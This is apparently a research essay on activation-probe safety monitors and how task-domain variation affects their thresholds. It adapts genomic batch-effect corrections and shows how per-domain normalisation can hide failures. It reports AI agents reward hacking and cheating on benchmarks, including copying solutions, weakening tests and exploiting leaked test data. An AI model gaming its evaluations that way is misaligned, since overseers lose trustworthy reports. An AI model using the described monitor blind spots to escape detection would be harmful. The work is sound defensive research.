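# Removing Task-Domain Variation from Activation-Based Safety Monitors Without Losing the Safety Signal

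## What an activation monitor measures and how the task domain shifts its score

A large language model breaks text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation monitor is a small detector that uses these vectors to score each run (one conversation, or one agent's trajectory on a task) for some kind of failure, such as deception, reward hacking (earning a high mark by exploiting a flaw in the grading), or hijacking by instructions an attacker has planted in a document. Runs that score above a threshold go to a reviewer.

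The scores also depend on what the run is about. Harmless medical conversations may consistently score higher than harmless coding sessions. A common remedy is to normalise the scores within each task domain by subtracting the domain's mean and usually dividing by its standard deviation. Genomics researchers have long used similar methods to correct for batch effects, which are differences caused by when, where or how a laboratory processed its samples, and they have learned some of the ways these methods go wrong. Whether normalising helps a safety monitor depends on why the domains' scores differ.

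### From activations to a flag

The monitor's detector is a probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b to get the score: s = w·x + b. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a run's activation lies along that direction.

One way to find w is to subtract the average activation of known benign runs from the average activation of known failing runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that such difference-in-means probes make reward hacking easy to monitor. Another way is logistic regression, which maps the score to a number p between 0 and 1, then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], summed over the training runs, where y is 1 for a failing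 run and 0 for a benign one. Logistic regression can learn to discount directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, which a difference of means cannot do, but it can also fit chance patterns in a small training set.

A run contains many tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is the mean. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*) found that the mean works badly on long inputs, where a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average. They instead took the highest value of a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) compared six rules and got the best results on their development data from an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.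 The choice of rule can decide how a change of domain affects the score.

A threshold then turns the score into a yes or no. Developers often choose the threshold by setting a limit on false alarms. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets it so that the probe flags 5% of the benign examples in its validation data. The table below uses invented counts to show how a monitor with that limit might classify 1,000 runs.

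| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Benign runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The failure rate is the share of runs that fail, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign runs that the monitor flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, just 15 of the 64 flagged runs fail, because benign runs outnumber failing ones 49 to 1.

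Researchers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random failing run scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how an alarm will behave. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. One monitor ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attacker's goal at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. The test was small, but errors this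 large within a single benchmark suggest that a fixed threshold may also be unreliable across domains.

### Why developers use probes

The main reason to use a probe is its lower cost. A second language model that reads every conversation can double the bill if it is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

The best-documented production case is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes matched the error of prompted Gemini classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper also describes a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at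 about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind put into production. The study covers only user inputs, and its main results concern only cyber misuse.

Other developers also use activation monitors. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers. OpenAI runs activation classifiers for sensitive domains on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

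Probes mostly serve as a first filter because few are accurate enough to use alone. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A first filter can have a higher false-positive rate than that, since a false alarm only triggers a second check. It still needs a threshold, and the same threshold usually has to work for coding, medicine, banking and every other domain users ask about.

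### A simple model of the score

A small equation is enough to describe what a change of domain can do:

s = a_d + Δy + ε

Here s is the score of a run in domain d, and y is its failure label, 1 if the run fails and 0 if it is benign. The domain offset a_d is the amount by which the domain shifts the scores of benign and failing runs alike. The separation Δ is the amount that failure adds to the score, and ε is noise with mean zero. The failure rate π_d, the share of runs in domain d with y = 1, also matters but does not appear in the equation.

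A linear probe scores an activation x as w·x + b. Suppose benign runs in domain d have an average activation m_d, and failure moves the activation by a vector v_d. The offset is then w·m_d + b, and the separation is w·v_d. Two domains share an offset only if the difference between their average benign activations is perpendicular to w, which is not guaranteed for a domain missing from the training data. They have the same separation only if failure moves activations equally far along w in both domains, so writing Δ without a subscript assumes that it does.

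Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and Δ = 2. The AUROC within a domain is then 0.92. In a domain whose offset is zero, a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of benign runs and 64% of failing ones. In a domain whose offset is 1, the same threshold flags 26% of benign runs, about five times the rate, and 91% of failing ones. The AUROC within that domain is still 0.92 because the offset doesn't change how its runs are ranked.

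In real scores, the noise can have a wider spread in one domain than in another, and it is rarely exactly normally distributed. The model is still useful because it separates three differences between domains, each of which needs a different response.

### Offset, failure rate and signal

A difference in offset, which shifts benign and attack scores by the same amount, is a nuisance. At a single threshold, the main probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% of benign security requests, such as a question about how a famous breach happened. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the security requests score about one standard deviation higher on average. Benign data alone cannot show whether this is a true offset, because that also depends on whether attack scores rose by the same amount.

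Another probe in the same study scored each prompt by its highest-scoring tokens. It flagged 1.12% of ordinary-length coding prompts, but 82.14% when the researchers buried prompts of this kind in very long stretches of code. With the same increase in length, the share of attacks it missed fell from 9.51% to zero. Scores rose for both kinds of prompt because a maximum over hundreds of thousands of tokens has more chances to include a high value than a maximum over a few hundred. Gao describes a simpler case in which a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step becomes a 40% chance over ten independent steps. The aggregation rule alone can therefore give a domain with longer runs an offset in its scores.

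Resetting the threshold is often enough to correct this kind of shift. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested thresholds carried from one dataset to another in vision-language models. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate gave rates as high as 79% on the new dataset. Resetting them using benign examples from the new dataset met the study's criterion in every configuration.

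A monitor should detect real differences in failure rate between domains. Suppose a coding agent can edit the tests that grade its code in one domain, and rigs them in 10% of runs. In a second domain the tests are locked, and it never rigs them. Benign runs score the same in both domains, so the offsets are equal. The first domain's mean is still 0.1Δ higher, because 10% of its runs score an extra Δ. Treating that gap as a quirk of the domain discards the evidence that the agent cheats there.

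The usual test sets give little idea of how large such gaps are in practice. McKenzie and colleagues made each of their evaluation datasets half high-stakes and half low-stakes, which is sensible for comparing probes but fixes the failure rate. When Cunningham and colleagues estimated costs, they assumed that harmful inputs make up a negligible share of real traffic. That assumption may well be right for bioweapons, but it is less safe for reward hacking, where an easily exploited grader could make failure common in one kind of task.

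The third difference lies in the signal. Failure may add less to the score in a new domain, or it may move activations in a direction that the probe does not measure. The mean-pooled linear probe in the Gemini study clearly shows the first problem, missing 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed in long contexts. An offset cannot explain this, because the benign scores hardly moved. The probe flagged 1.05% of ordinary coding prompts and 0.5% of the long ones, and under the simple model, a downward shift of that size would have raised the misses to only about 20%. Instead, Δ collapsed. If a harmful request fills 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, averaging divides its contribution by 900. Kramár and colleagues recovered most of the attacks by changing the probe. Their selected design, which averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, missed 3.03% of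 them.

The five probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) were likely measuring the wrong direction. They separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test. But when tested at the original thresholds on 70 harmless requests matched to harmful ones, each probe scored between 48 and 69 of them as harmful. Choosing new thresholds with labelled matched pairs still left an error of 23–33%, so an offset alone does not explain the errors. This suggests that the probes had learned to detect alarming subject matter, which the matched requests share, more than harmful intent, though the study leaves the cause open.

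### What happens without labels

When a monitor meets a new domain, its operators usually have scores and no failure labels. The average of those scores is

mean score in domain d = a_d + Δπ_d

and the two terms arrive already added together. With Δ = 2, a mean that is 0.2 higher than elsewhere could come from an offset of 0.2 and no extra failures. It could equally come from no offset and a failure rate ten percentage points higher. If Δ has changed as well, there are more ways still to reach the same number. The shape of the distribution can help, since a large group of failing runs makes a second hump. At a failure rate of 1% or 2% the hump shrinks to a few high scores, and a domain with a long tail of odd but benign runs produces those too.

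Alarm counts are also hard to interpret. In Gao's AgentDojo test, every correct alarm at the 5% threshold came from tasks set in the messaging program Slack. Attacks might have succeeded more often in those tasks, the signal might have been stronger, or Slack tasks might have scored higher in general. The main activation monitor raised only two correct alarms, too few to tell which explanation is right.

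Per-domain normalisation subtracts each domain's whole mean. When the domains have equal failure rates and the same signal, this removes the differences in offset, and one threshold can serve them all. When failure rates differ, the subtraction also removes Δπ_d. This term is largest in the domain where the model fails most, so failing runs there become harder to flag. In either case, normalisation cannot restore a lost signal, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number do not change the order of a domain's runs. A probe with an AUROC of 0.6 in banking before normalisation still has an AUROC of 0.6 there afterwards.

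## How genomics removes batch effects

Biologists face the same ambiguity when they pool measurements from several laboratories, because each reading is the sum of a biological value and a laboratory effect. Suppose two laboratories measure the expression of one gene, meaning how actively cells are using it, on a logarithmic scale. The true value is 5 in healthy tissue and 7 in tumours. Laboratory B uses a different lot of chemicals, which makes every reading there 3 units too high. A healthy sample at laboratory B therefore reads 8, higher than the 7 for a tumour at laboratory A.

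Those 3 units are a batch effect. The recorded batch is usually a laboratory or a processing date, but the date is often a proxy for an unrecorded cause. Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2014), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, mention the technician, the temperature and the day's ozone level. They note that in many experiments such influences are larger than the biological signal.

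### Subtracting each batch's mean

The simplest correction is to subtract each laboratory's average reading from all of its readings. The table shows this for four samples, first with one healthy sample and one tumour at each laboratory, then with three of the four samples at laboratory A. The last column shows the result of using a linear model instead.

| Design | Sample | Laboratory | Reading | Minus laboratory mean | Linear model |
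|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Healthy | A | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| | Tumour | A | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| | Healthy | B | 8 | −1 | 5 |
| | Tumour | B | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Unbalanced | Healthy | A | 5 | −0.67 | 5 |
| | Healthy | A | 5 | −0.67 | 5 |
| | Tumour | A | 7 | 1.33 | 7 |
| | Tumour | B | 10 | 0 | 7 |

In the balanced design, tumours make up half the samples at each laboratory, so they raise both means equally. Subtracting each laboratory's mean removes the 3 units and keeps the true gap of 2 between tumour and healthy tissue. In the unbalanced design, the gap between the group averages shrinks to 1.33, because the tumour at B is the only sample there, so its reading equals B's mean and drops to 0. If A had handled only healthy tissue and B only tumours, all four adjusted readings would be 0.

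### Adjusting with a linear model

A linear model avoids this by estimating the tumour effect and the laboratory effect together:

Y = α + βx + γz + ε

Here Y is the reading, x is 1 for a tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, and z is 1 for laboratory B and 0 for A. We fit α, β and γ by minimising the sum of the squared errors ε². In the unbalanced design, only A has both kinds of tissue, so we estimate the tumour effect from A alone, as β = 7 − 5 = 2. B's reading of 10 is 3 more than 5 + 2, so the laboratory effect γ is 3. Subtracting only γz from each reading recovers the true values.

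Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*, derive the estimate of β for any number of batches. With two laboratories, it reduces to

β = (S_xY − S_xz S_zY / S_zz) / (S_xx − S_xz² / S_zz)

where S_xY, for example, multiplies each sample's deviation from the mean of x by its deviation from the mean of Y, and adds up the products. In the unbalanced design, the top line comes to 1.33 and the bottom line to 0.67, which gives 2. Mean subtraction makes the correction in the top line but not the one in the bottom line, where S_xx is 1, so it stops at 1.33.

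In a balanced design, S_xz is zero, so the laboratory drops out of the formula. Leaving out the batch term then doesn't bias the estimate of β, as Li and colleagues point out, but it does make it less precise. When laboratory and tissue coincide exactly, the denominator is zero and β cannot be estimated from the data.

Researchers can include the batch term in their final analysis or clean the data first. Cleaning first is convenient because any later method can use the result, but it subtracts the same estimated shift from every sample in a batch, so the samples are no longer independent. Li and colleagues show that tests that ignore this dependence usually produce p-values that are too small, especially in unbalanced designs.

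### ComBat

A real experiment measures thousands of genes, and a laboratory can shift each by a different amount. With only a handful of samples per batch, an estimate of any single gene's shift is mostly noise. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 to deal with this. According to their abstract, reproduced on Boston University's web page *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch. Most studies using microarrays, the chips that measure many genes at once, had far fewer.

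ComBat borrows information across genes. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, give its model for gene g in sample j of batch i:

Y_ijg = α_g + X_ij β_g + γ_ig + δ_ig ε_ijg

Here α_g is the gene's overall level, X_ij records the sample's biological group, and β_g is that group's effect on the gene. The batch adds a shift γ_ig and multiplies the noise by a scale δ_ig. The method has four steps.

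1. Fit the linear model for each gene, subtract the overall level and the group effect, and divide by the gene's residual standard deviation σ_g. The result, Z_ijg = (Y_ijg − α_g − X_ij β_g) / σ_g, puts all genes on one scale and leaves only noise and batch effects.
2. For each gene in each batch, take the mean and variance of Z. These are the raw estimates of the shift and the squared scale.
3. Pull each raw estimate towards what is typical for the batch. ComBat assumes that the shifts of all the genes in a batch follow a normal distribution and the squared scales an inverse-gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers), and it estimates both distributions from the data. This is the "empirical Bayes" part.
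4. Remove the shrunken shift γ* and scale δ*, then put the biology back: Y*_ijg = (σ_g / δ*_ig)(Z_ijg − γ*_ig) + α_g + X_ij β_g.

For the shift, the shrinkage in step 3 is a weighted average:

γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ²γ̄) / (nτ² + δ²)

Here n is the number of samples in the batch, γ̂ is the gene's raw shift, γ̄ is the average shift over all genes in the batch, τ² is the variance of the shifts between genes, and δ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose a gene's raw shift is 2, the average is 0.5, τ² is 0.25 and δ² is 1. With 4 samples, ComBat uses a shift of 1.25. With 40 samples, it gives the gene's own data more weight and uses 1.86.

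*Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) compared six batch-adjustment programs and found that ComBat performed best on most metrics. But *AutoComBat*, which adapts ComBat to medical images, notes that ComBat's pooling across features assumes a batch affects different features in similar ways. It also gives five samples as the minimum batch size.

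Zhang and colleagues describe two variants of ComBat that matter for monitoring. The first corrects the shift but not the scale, for cases where a difference in spread may be real, such as when patient samples vary more than cells grown in a dish. The second holds one batch fixed as a reference and adjusts every other batch to match it. In ordinary ComBat, adding a new batch changes the adjusted values of all the old ones, so a diagnostic test built on the old values may need rebuilding. Using the training set as the reference avoids this because its values stay fixed.

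### When nobody recorded the batches

ComBat needs to know which batch each sample came from. Surrogate variable analysis, or SVA, estimates the hidden influences from the data. In the notation of Parker and colleagues, the model is

X = BS + ΓG + U

where X holds the expression of every gene in every sample, S holds the known biological groups, G the unknown influences, and U independent noise. B and Γ say how strongly each gene responds to the groups and to the hidden influences.

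SVA repeats two steps. It estimates the probability that each gene is affected by hidden influences but not by the biological group, then weights the genes by these probabilities and looks for the patterns across samples that account for most of the remaining variation. Once the patterns stop changing, they stand in for the missing batch records, and a regression removes their effect. The method works because some genes respond to the batch but not to the disease.

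Parker and colleagues extended SVA to new patients, whose batch and diagnosis are unknown. Their "frozen" version adds one new sample at a time to the training data and reuses the weights and coefficients estimated from that data. It clearly improved prediction in five of nine gene-expression studies, by at most seven percentage points, and the other four results were inconclusive. In simulations, the benefit fell away once the correlation between batch and outcome in the training data exceeded 0.85, because SVA could no longer separate the two.

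Using the known groups to protect the biological signal can also exaggerate it, as Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016) explain in *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*. By chance, the estimated averages of two groups often lie further apart than the true ones, and removing variation around those estimates makes the groups look more distinct than they are. Their method, FAbatch, replaces each sample's known group with a probability predicted by a model trained on the other batches.

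### Translating the method to monitors

The parts of a batch-correction problem correspond closely to those of a monitoring problem.

| Genomics | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| Sample | Run |
| Gene | One coordinate of the activation, or the probe's score |
| Batch | Domain |
| Biological group | Failure label |
| Shift γ | Domain offset a_d |
| Group effect β | Separation Δ |
| Share of tumours in a batch | Failure rate π_d |

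The score equation s = a_d + Δy + ε is ComBat's model for a single gene, with α and γ combined into a_d and every scale set to 1. Per-domain normalisation corresponds to subtracting batch means without ComBat's two safeguards, the group term and the shrinkage.

A developer could correct either the activations or the finished score. With a fixed linear probe, the choice makes no practical difference for shifts, because subtracting a domain's mean activation changes every score in the domain by the same amount. The choice matters for scaling, because dividing each activation coordinate by its own scale, unlike dividing the finished score, changes how much each coordinate counts towards the score. The domain effectively gets a new probe direction, which may rank its runs better or worse than the old one.

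ComBat also treats every coordinate separately. In *Correcting Nuisance Variation using Wasserstein Distance*, Tabak, Fan and colleagues (2019) studied embeddings, the vectors a neural network computes to summarise its input, for microscope images of cells. They warn that embedding coordinates are often correlated, so a batch can affect many of them jointly. Some newer methods allow for this. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) describes CovBat, which runs ComBat and then corrects differences in how features vary together. The method in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* (2026) can use either a shift and scale for each gene or a full matrix that can mix genes. For an activation with 4,000 coordinates, the shifts and scales require 8,000 numbers per domain. The full matrix requires about 16 million, far more than we could estimate from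 a few hundred runs without strong extra assumptions.

### Where the analogy breaks

The most serious difference is that nobody knows the failure labels at deployment. A developer can include them as a covariate in labelled training domains, but not in a new domain. Parker and colleagues describe the same obstacle in medicine, where the patient's group is what a diagnostic test has to predict. Hornung and colleagues explain that when researchers apply ComBat to a new batch, they keep the gene-level estimates from the training data and drop the group term. ComBat then estimates the shift from healthy and diseased samples together. A batch with a higher proportion of diseased samples gets a larger shift, and the correction subtracts some of the disease signal, just as per-domain normalisation subtracts Δπ_d.

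Predicting the group labels doesn't solve this problem, because FAbatch first standardises each batch, which removes any difference between batch means caused by unequal group sizes.

In *BatMan*, Ni, Liu and Qin (2022) tested ComBat without groups for predicting cancer patients' survival from small RNA molecules. Their alternative leaves the measurements uncorrected and fits the survival model by comparing patients only with others in the same batch, so any shift common to the batch cancels out. In simulations with batch effects, it beat ComBat in nearly every scenario, though its accuracy was also measured by comparing patients only within batches. A developer could similarly train a probe by comparing failing and benign runs only within a domain. That might give a better direction w, but it would not supply a threshold that works across domains.

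A monitor may also produce too few measurements for these methods. ComBat can work with five samples because it pools information across thousands of genes in the same batch, whereas a probe gives each run only one score. A developer with fifty domains could shrink each domain's offset towards the average domain, but this would help least in an unusual domain, where a correction matters most. SVA relies on genes that respond to the batch but not to the disease, and a single score has no counterpart to them. Activations have thousands of coordinates to pool, but a domain probably raises some and lowers others. The average shift would then be near zero, and ComBat would mostly just make each correction smaller.

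Finally, a domain can cause failures, whereas the date a sample is processed has no effect on whether the patient has cancer. If one batch contains more tumours than another, that is because of how researchers assigned the samples, and they can prevent it by spreading tumour and normal samples across all batches. If a coding agent rigs its tests only in domains where it can edit them, the domain itself causes the higher failure rate, and reassigning runs would not change that. Hornung and colleagues count some biological differences between populations as batch effects, but only those unrelated to the signal of interest. Their definition therefore excludes differences in failure rate, which are the signal of interest here.

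### Batch correction on neural-network embeddings

No published study appears to have applied ComBat to a language model's activations. The closest work on text, *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025), instead used linear erasure, which edited text embeddings so that no linear classifier could recover a document's source or language. In one multilingual search task, the share of queries whose top result was the right document rose from 18% to 83%. Clustering by topic also improved for all ten embedding models. These results are encouraging for domains that are purely a nuisance, but finding documents on the same subject is a different task from detecting failures.

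The nearest case that does use ComBat comes from brain imaging. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied BrainLM and SwiFT, two large neural networks trained on functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They trained classifiers on embeddings of each person's scan to predict either where the scan was made or the person's diagnosis. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies, in per cent, on ADHD-200, a collection of scans of people with and without attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The linear classifier is linear discriminant analysis, and the non-linear one is a support vector machine.

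| Embedding and classifier | Site, before ComBat | Site, after | Diagnosis, before ComBat | Diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear | 94.30 | 28.51 | 66.67 | 65.79 |
| BrainLM, non-linear | 89.91 | 64.04 | 67.54 | 68.42 |
| SwiFT, linear | 89.47 | 25.44 | 71.05 | 60.96 |
| SwiFT, non-linear | 85.09 | 52.19 | 68.42 | 65.79 |

Before correction, the site was far easier to predict from the embeddings than the diagnosis was. ComBat removed nearly all the site information the linear classifier could use. The largest of the nine sites supplied 214 of the 760 participants, so always guessing that site would be right about 28% of the time. The non-linear classifier still did much better than that after correction, which fits Tabak and colleagues' warning that matching each coordinate's mean and spread leaves the relations between coordinates in place. The variation that remains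 might affect a more flexible monitor even if it doesn't affect a linear probe.

Tao and colleagues describe diagnostic accuracy as essentially unchanged after ComBat, which is true for BrainLM. With SwiFT, however, the linear classifier lost ten points and ended below the 64% it would get by always answering "no ADHD". ComBat may have removed real information about the disorder, but part of the loss may have come from removing information about the site, and the accuracies alone can't distinguish the two. Two of the nine sites contributed no ADHD patients, so a classifier that recognised the site could rule out ADHD for everyone scanned there.

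In pathology, *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applied ComBat to embeddings of tissue slides from different medical centres, in 48 combinations of model, dataset and method of pooling the image patches. A measure combining accuracy with robustness to differences between centres fell in 34 of them and rose in 14, with an average drop of 0.63 percentage points.

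## What happens to a monitor's scores when they are normalised by domain

Per-domain normalisation replaces each score s with

z = (s − M_d) / S_d

where M_d and S_d are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores from domain d, including those of failing runs. The score equation s = a_d + Δy + ε shows how much the failing runs contribute.

### How the failure rate enters the mean and the spread

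The domain's mean score is, as before,

M_d = a_d + π_dΔ

The label y is 1 for a share π_d of the runs and 0 for the rest, so its variance is π_d(1 − π_d). If the noise ε is independent of y and has variance σ², the variance of the scores is

S_d² = σ² + π_d(1 − π_d)Δ²

Subtracting M_d puts the average benign run at −π_dΔ and the average failing run at (1 − π_d)Δ. The offset a_d has gone, but benign runs now sit lower wherever the model fails more often. The gap between the benign levels of domains A and B was |a_A − a_B| before the subtraction and is |π_A − π_B|Δ afterwards. Subtracting the mean therefore brings the benign levels closer together only if

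|a_A − a_B| > |π_A − π_B|Δ

When failures are rare everywhere, this condition is easy to meet. With Δ = 2 and no failure rate above 5%, the gap after subtraction is at most 0.1. In the Gemini study, benign security requests scored about one standard deviation higher than ordinary coding prompts. With Δ = 2, subtracting the mean would widen that gap only if the failure rates differed by more than 50 percentage points. But if the offsets differ by only 0.3 and the failure rates are 30% and 2%, subtraction widens the gap to 0.56.

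The same gap appears in work on image embeddings. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied edits that give two groups of images the same average embedding, and therefore the same mean on every linear score. Suppose the share of positives is β higher in one group, and positives score d higher than negatives on average in both groups. They proved that negatives in the group with more positives must then score βd lower on average than negatives in the other group, whatever the shape of the noise.

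### A worked example

Let Δ = 2 and σ = 1, with normally distributed noise. Domain A has an offset of 0 and a failure rate of 30%, and domain B has an offset of 1.5 and a failure rate of 2%. The table shows what a monitor flags when it applies a threshold of 1.645 to each of four versions of the score.

| Score | Domain | Benign runs flagged | Failing runs flagged | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
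| Raw | A | 5.0% | 63.9% | 22.7% |
| | B | 44.2% | 96.8% | 45.3% |
| Minus domain mean | A | 1.2% | 40.3% | 13.0% |
| | B | 4.6% | 62.4% | 5.8% |
| z-score | A | 0.2% | 20.3% | 6.2% |
| | B | 4.0% | 59.9% | 5.1% |
| Minus benign mean | A | 5.0% | 63.9% | 22.7% |
| | B | 5.0% | 63.9% | 6.2% |

The raw threshold is unusable in B, where it flags 44% of benign runs. Subtracting the domain mean reduces this to 4.6%. The condition above holds, since the offsets differ by 1.5 and the new gap is only 0.56. However, the false-alarm rate does not measure how many unsafe runs the monitor still catches.

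Normalising by domain makes the monitor miss more failures in A. A's mean score is 0.6, all of which comes from failing runs, so subtracting it lowers recall from 64% to 40%. Dividing by the standard deviation then halves the remaining recall. Failing runs raise A's standard deviation to 1.36, compared with 1.04 in B, so the division shrinks A's high scores more. In 1,000 runs from A, the z-scored monitor catches 61 of the 300 failures. It also flags almost the same share of runs in both domains, although the model fails fifteen times as often in A.

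Skipping the division, as one variant of ComBat does, would avoid the second loss. Dividing helps when the noise is wider in one domain, but the divisor should then be the standard deviation of the benign runs alone. Likewise, the number subtracted should be the benign mean a_d, which a developer can estimate from runs known to be benign. This gives 5% false positives and 64% recall in both domains.

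A better probe does not rescue the z-score. The average z-score of a failing run is (1 − π_d)Δ / S_d, and as Δ grows it approaches an upper limit of

√((1 − π_d) / π_d)

The limit holds for any distribution of scores, and it drops below the threshold of 1.645 once the failure rate passes 27%. At a failure rate of 30%, the limit is 1.53. With Δ = 20, the scores of benign and failing runs would practically never overlap, yet at this rate the z-scored monitor would catch only 12% of the failures in A, because failures make up so much of the domain that a typical one no longer has an unusual score.

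### Failure rates measured across task suites

Real failure rates can differ by at least as much as in this example. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three kinds of machine-learning task on synthetic tables. Each task contained a shortcut that could raise the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one task, data from the same users or devices appeared in both the training and public test sets, so an agent could look up an answer instead of predicting it. Agents hacked 82.5% of runs on that task, based on the average of two language-model judges. The rate was 72.5% on the task where test rows had near-duplicates in the training data, and 16.3% on the task where the labels were coin flips and there was nothing to learn.

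Part of that last difference may come from the definition of hacking, because the judges were told not to count reading the test labels as hacking unless the submitted solution exploited them. The two judges also agreed least on this task, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%, but even the higher rate is far below those on the other two tasks.

With these three rates in the score model, and again with Δ = 2 and σ = 1, a monitor that flagged z-scores above 1.645 would catch 4% of the hacked runs in the first task, 5% in the second and 36% in the coin-flip task. It would flag 3.6%, 3.5% and 6.5% of all runs in those tasks, so the task with the least hacking would have the highest alert rate.

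Differences between whole benchmarks can be larger still, though they are harder to interpret. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks for scores that the agent had not earned by the intended means. The audit found such scores in 67.0% of the runs from Frontier Science, where agents mostly copied solutions from the source papers. The rate was 4.5% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, 1.0% on a web-browsing suite, and zero in five other sets of runs. Some of this spread has causes other than domain. The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed, and those runs came from GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6, whereas the default model elsewhere was Claude Opus 4.8. For five of the benchmarks, the audit covered only runs already flagged as suspicious. The count also includes runs in which the agent did not try to cheat but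 a faulty grader gave credit for invalid work.

*TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, lies near the bottom of the range. Two language-model judges examined 1,393 runs for tricks such as weakened tests and empty patches, and five of the seven agents had rates of 1.5% or less. Cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fall in between. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the five models tested tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes its figures as lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

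These rates can vary within a domain. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a 2026 study of five models in text-based games, found that hack rates rose with task difficulty across most models and games. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents had cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on its longest tasks. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also suggests that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the rate.

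The domains with the highest failure rates can change with a new model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often models exploited flawed instructions or scoring rules in eight settings, and the ranking of the settings differed from model to model. The paper also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reasoning training, which raised the exploit rate by an average of 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. Failure rates measured on an older model may therefore be a poor guide to a newer model's, especially in coding.

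Normalisation can hide a change in a domain's failure rate over time, just as it hides a difference between domains. Suppose the failure rate in one domain rises from 2% to 30% after a model update. If the operator recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the new runs, the share of runs flagged at a z-score of 1.645 rises only from 5.1% to 6.2%. If the operator keeps the old mean and standard deviation, it rises to 20.8%. That larger rise wouldn't prove that the model had got worse, because a new offset in the scores could also cause it, but it would prompt the operator to investigate.

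Labelled datasets of agent runs usually don't provide the missing base rates. METR's MALT dataset contains 10,919 agent transcripts, with labels for reward hacking and other behaviour. METR found the natural examples of reward hacking partly through keyword searches and anomalous scores, and it warns that the frequencies of the labels are not meaningful base rates.

### Ranks and equal alert quotas

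Rank normalisation replaces each score with its percentile within its domain. Flagging every run above the 95th percentile then flags 5% of the runs in each domain, however often the model fails there.

A quota limits recall. In domain A, where 30% of runs fail, even a perfect monitor limited to flagging 5% of runs could catch at most one failure in six. The probe in the example comes close to this limit, with a recall of 16%. In domain B, 50 of every 1,000 runs get an alert and only 20 fail, so at least 30 of the alerts must be false. In a domain with no failures, 5% of runs would still get an alert.

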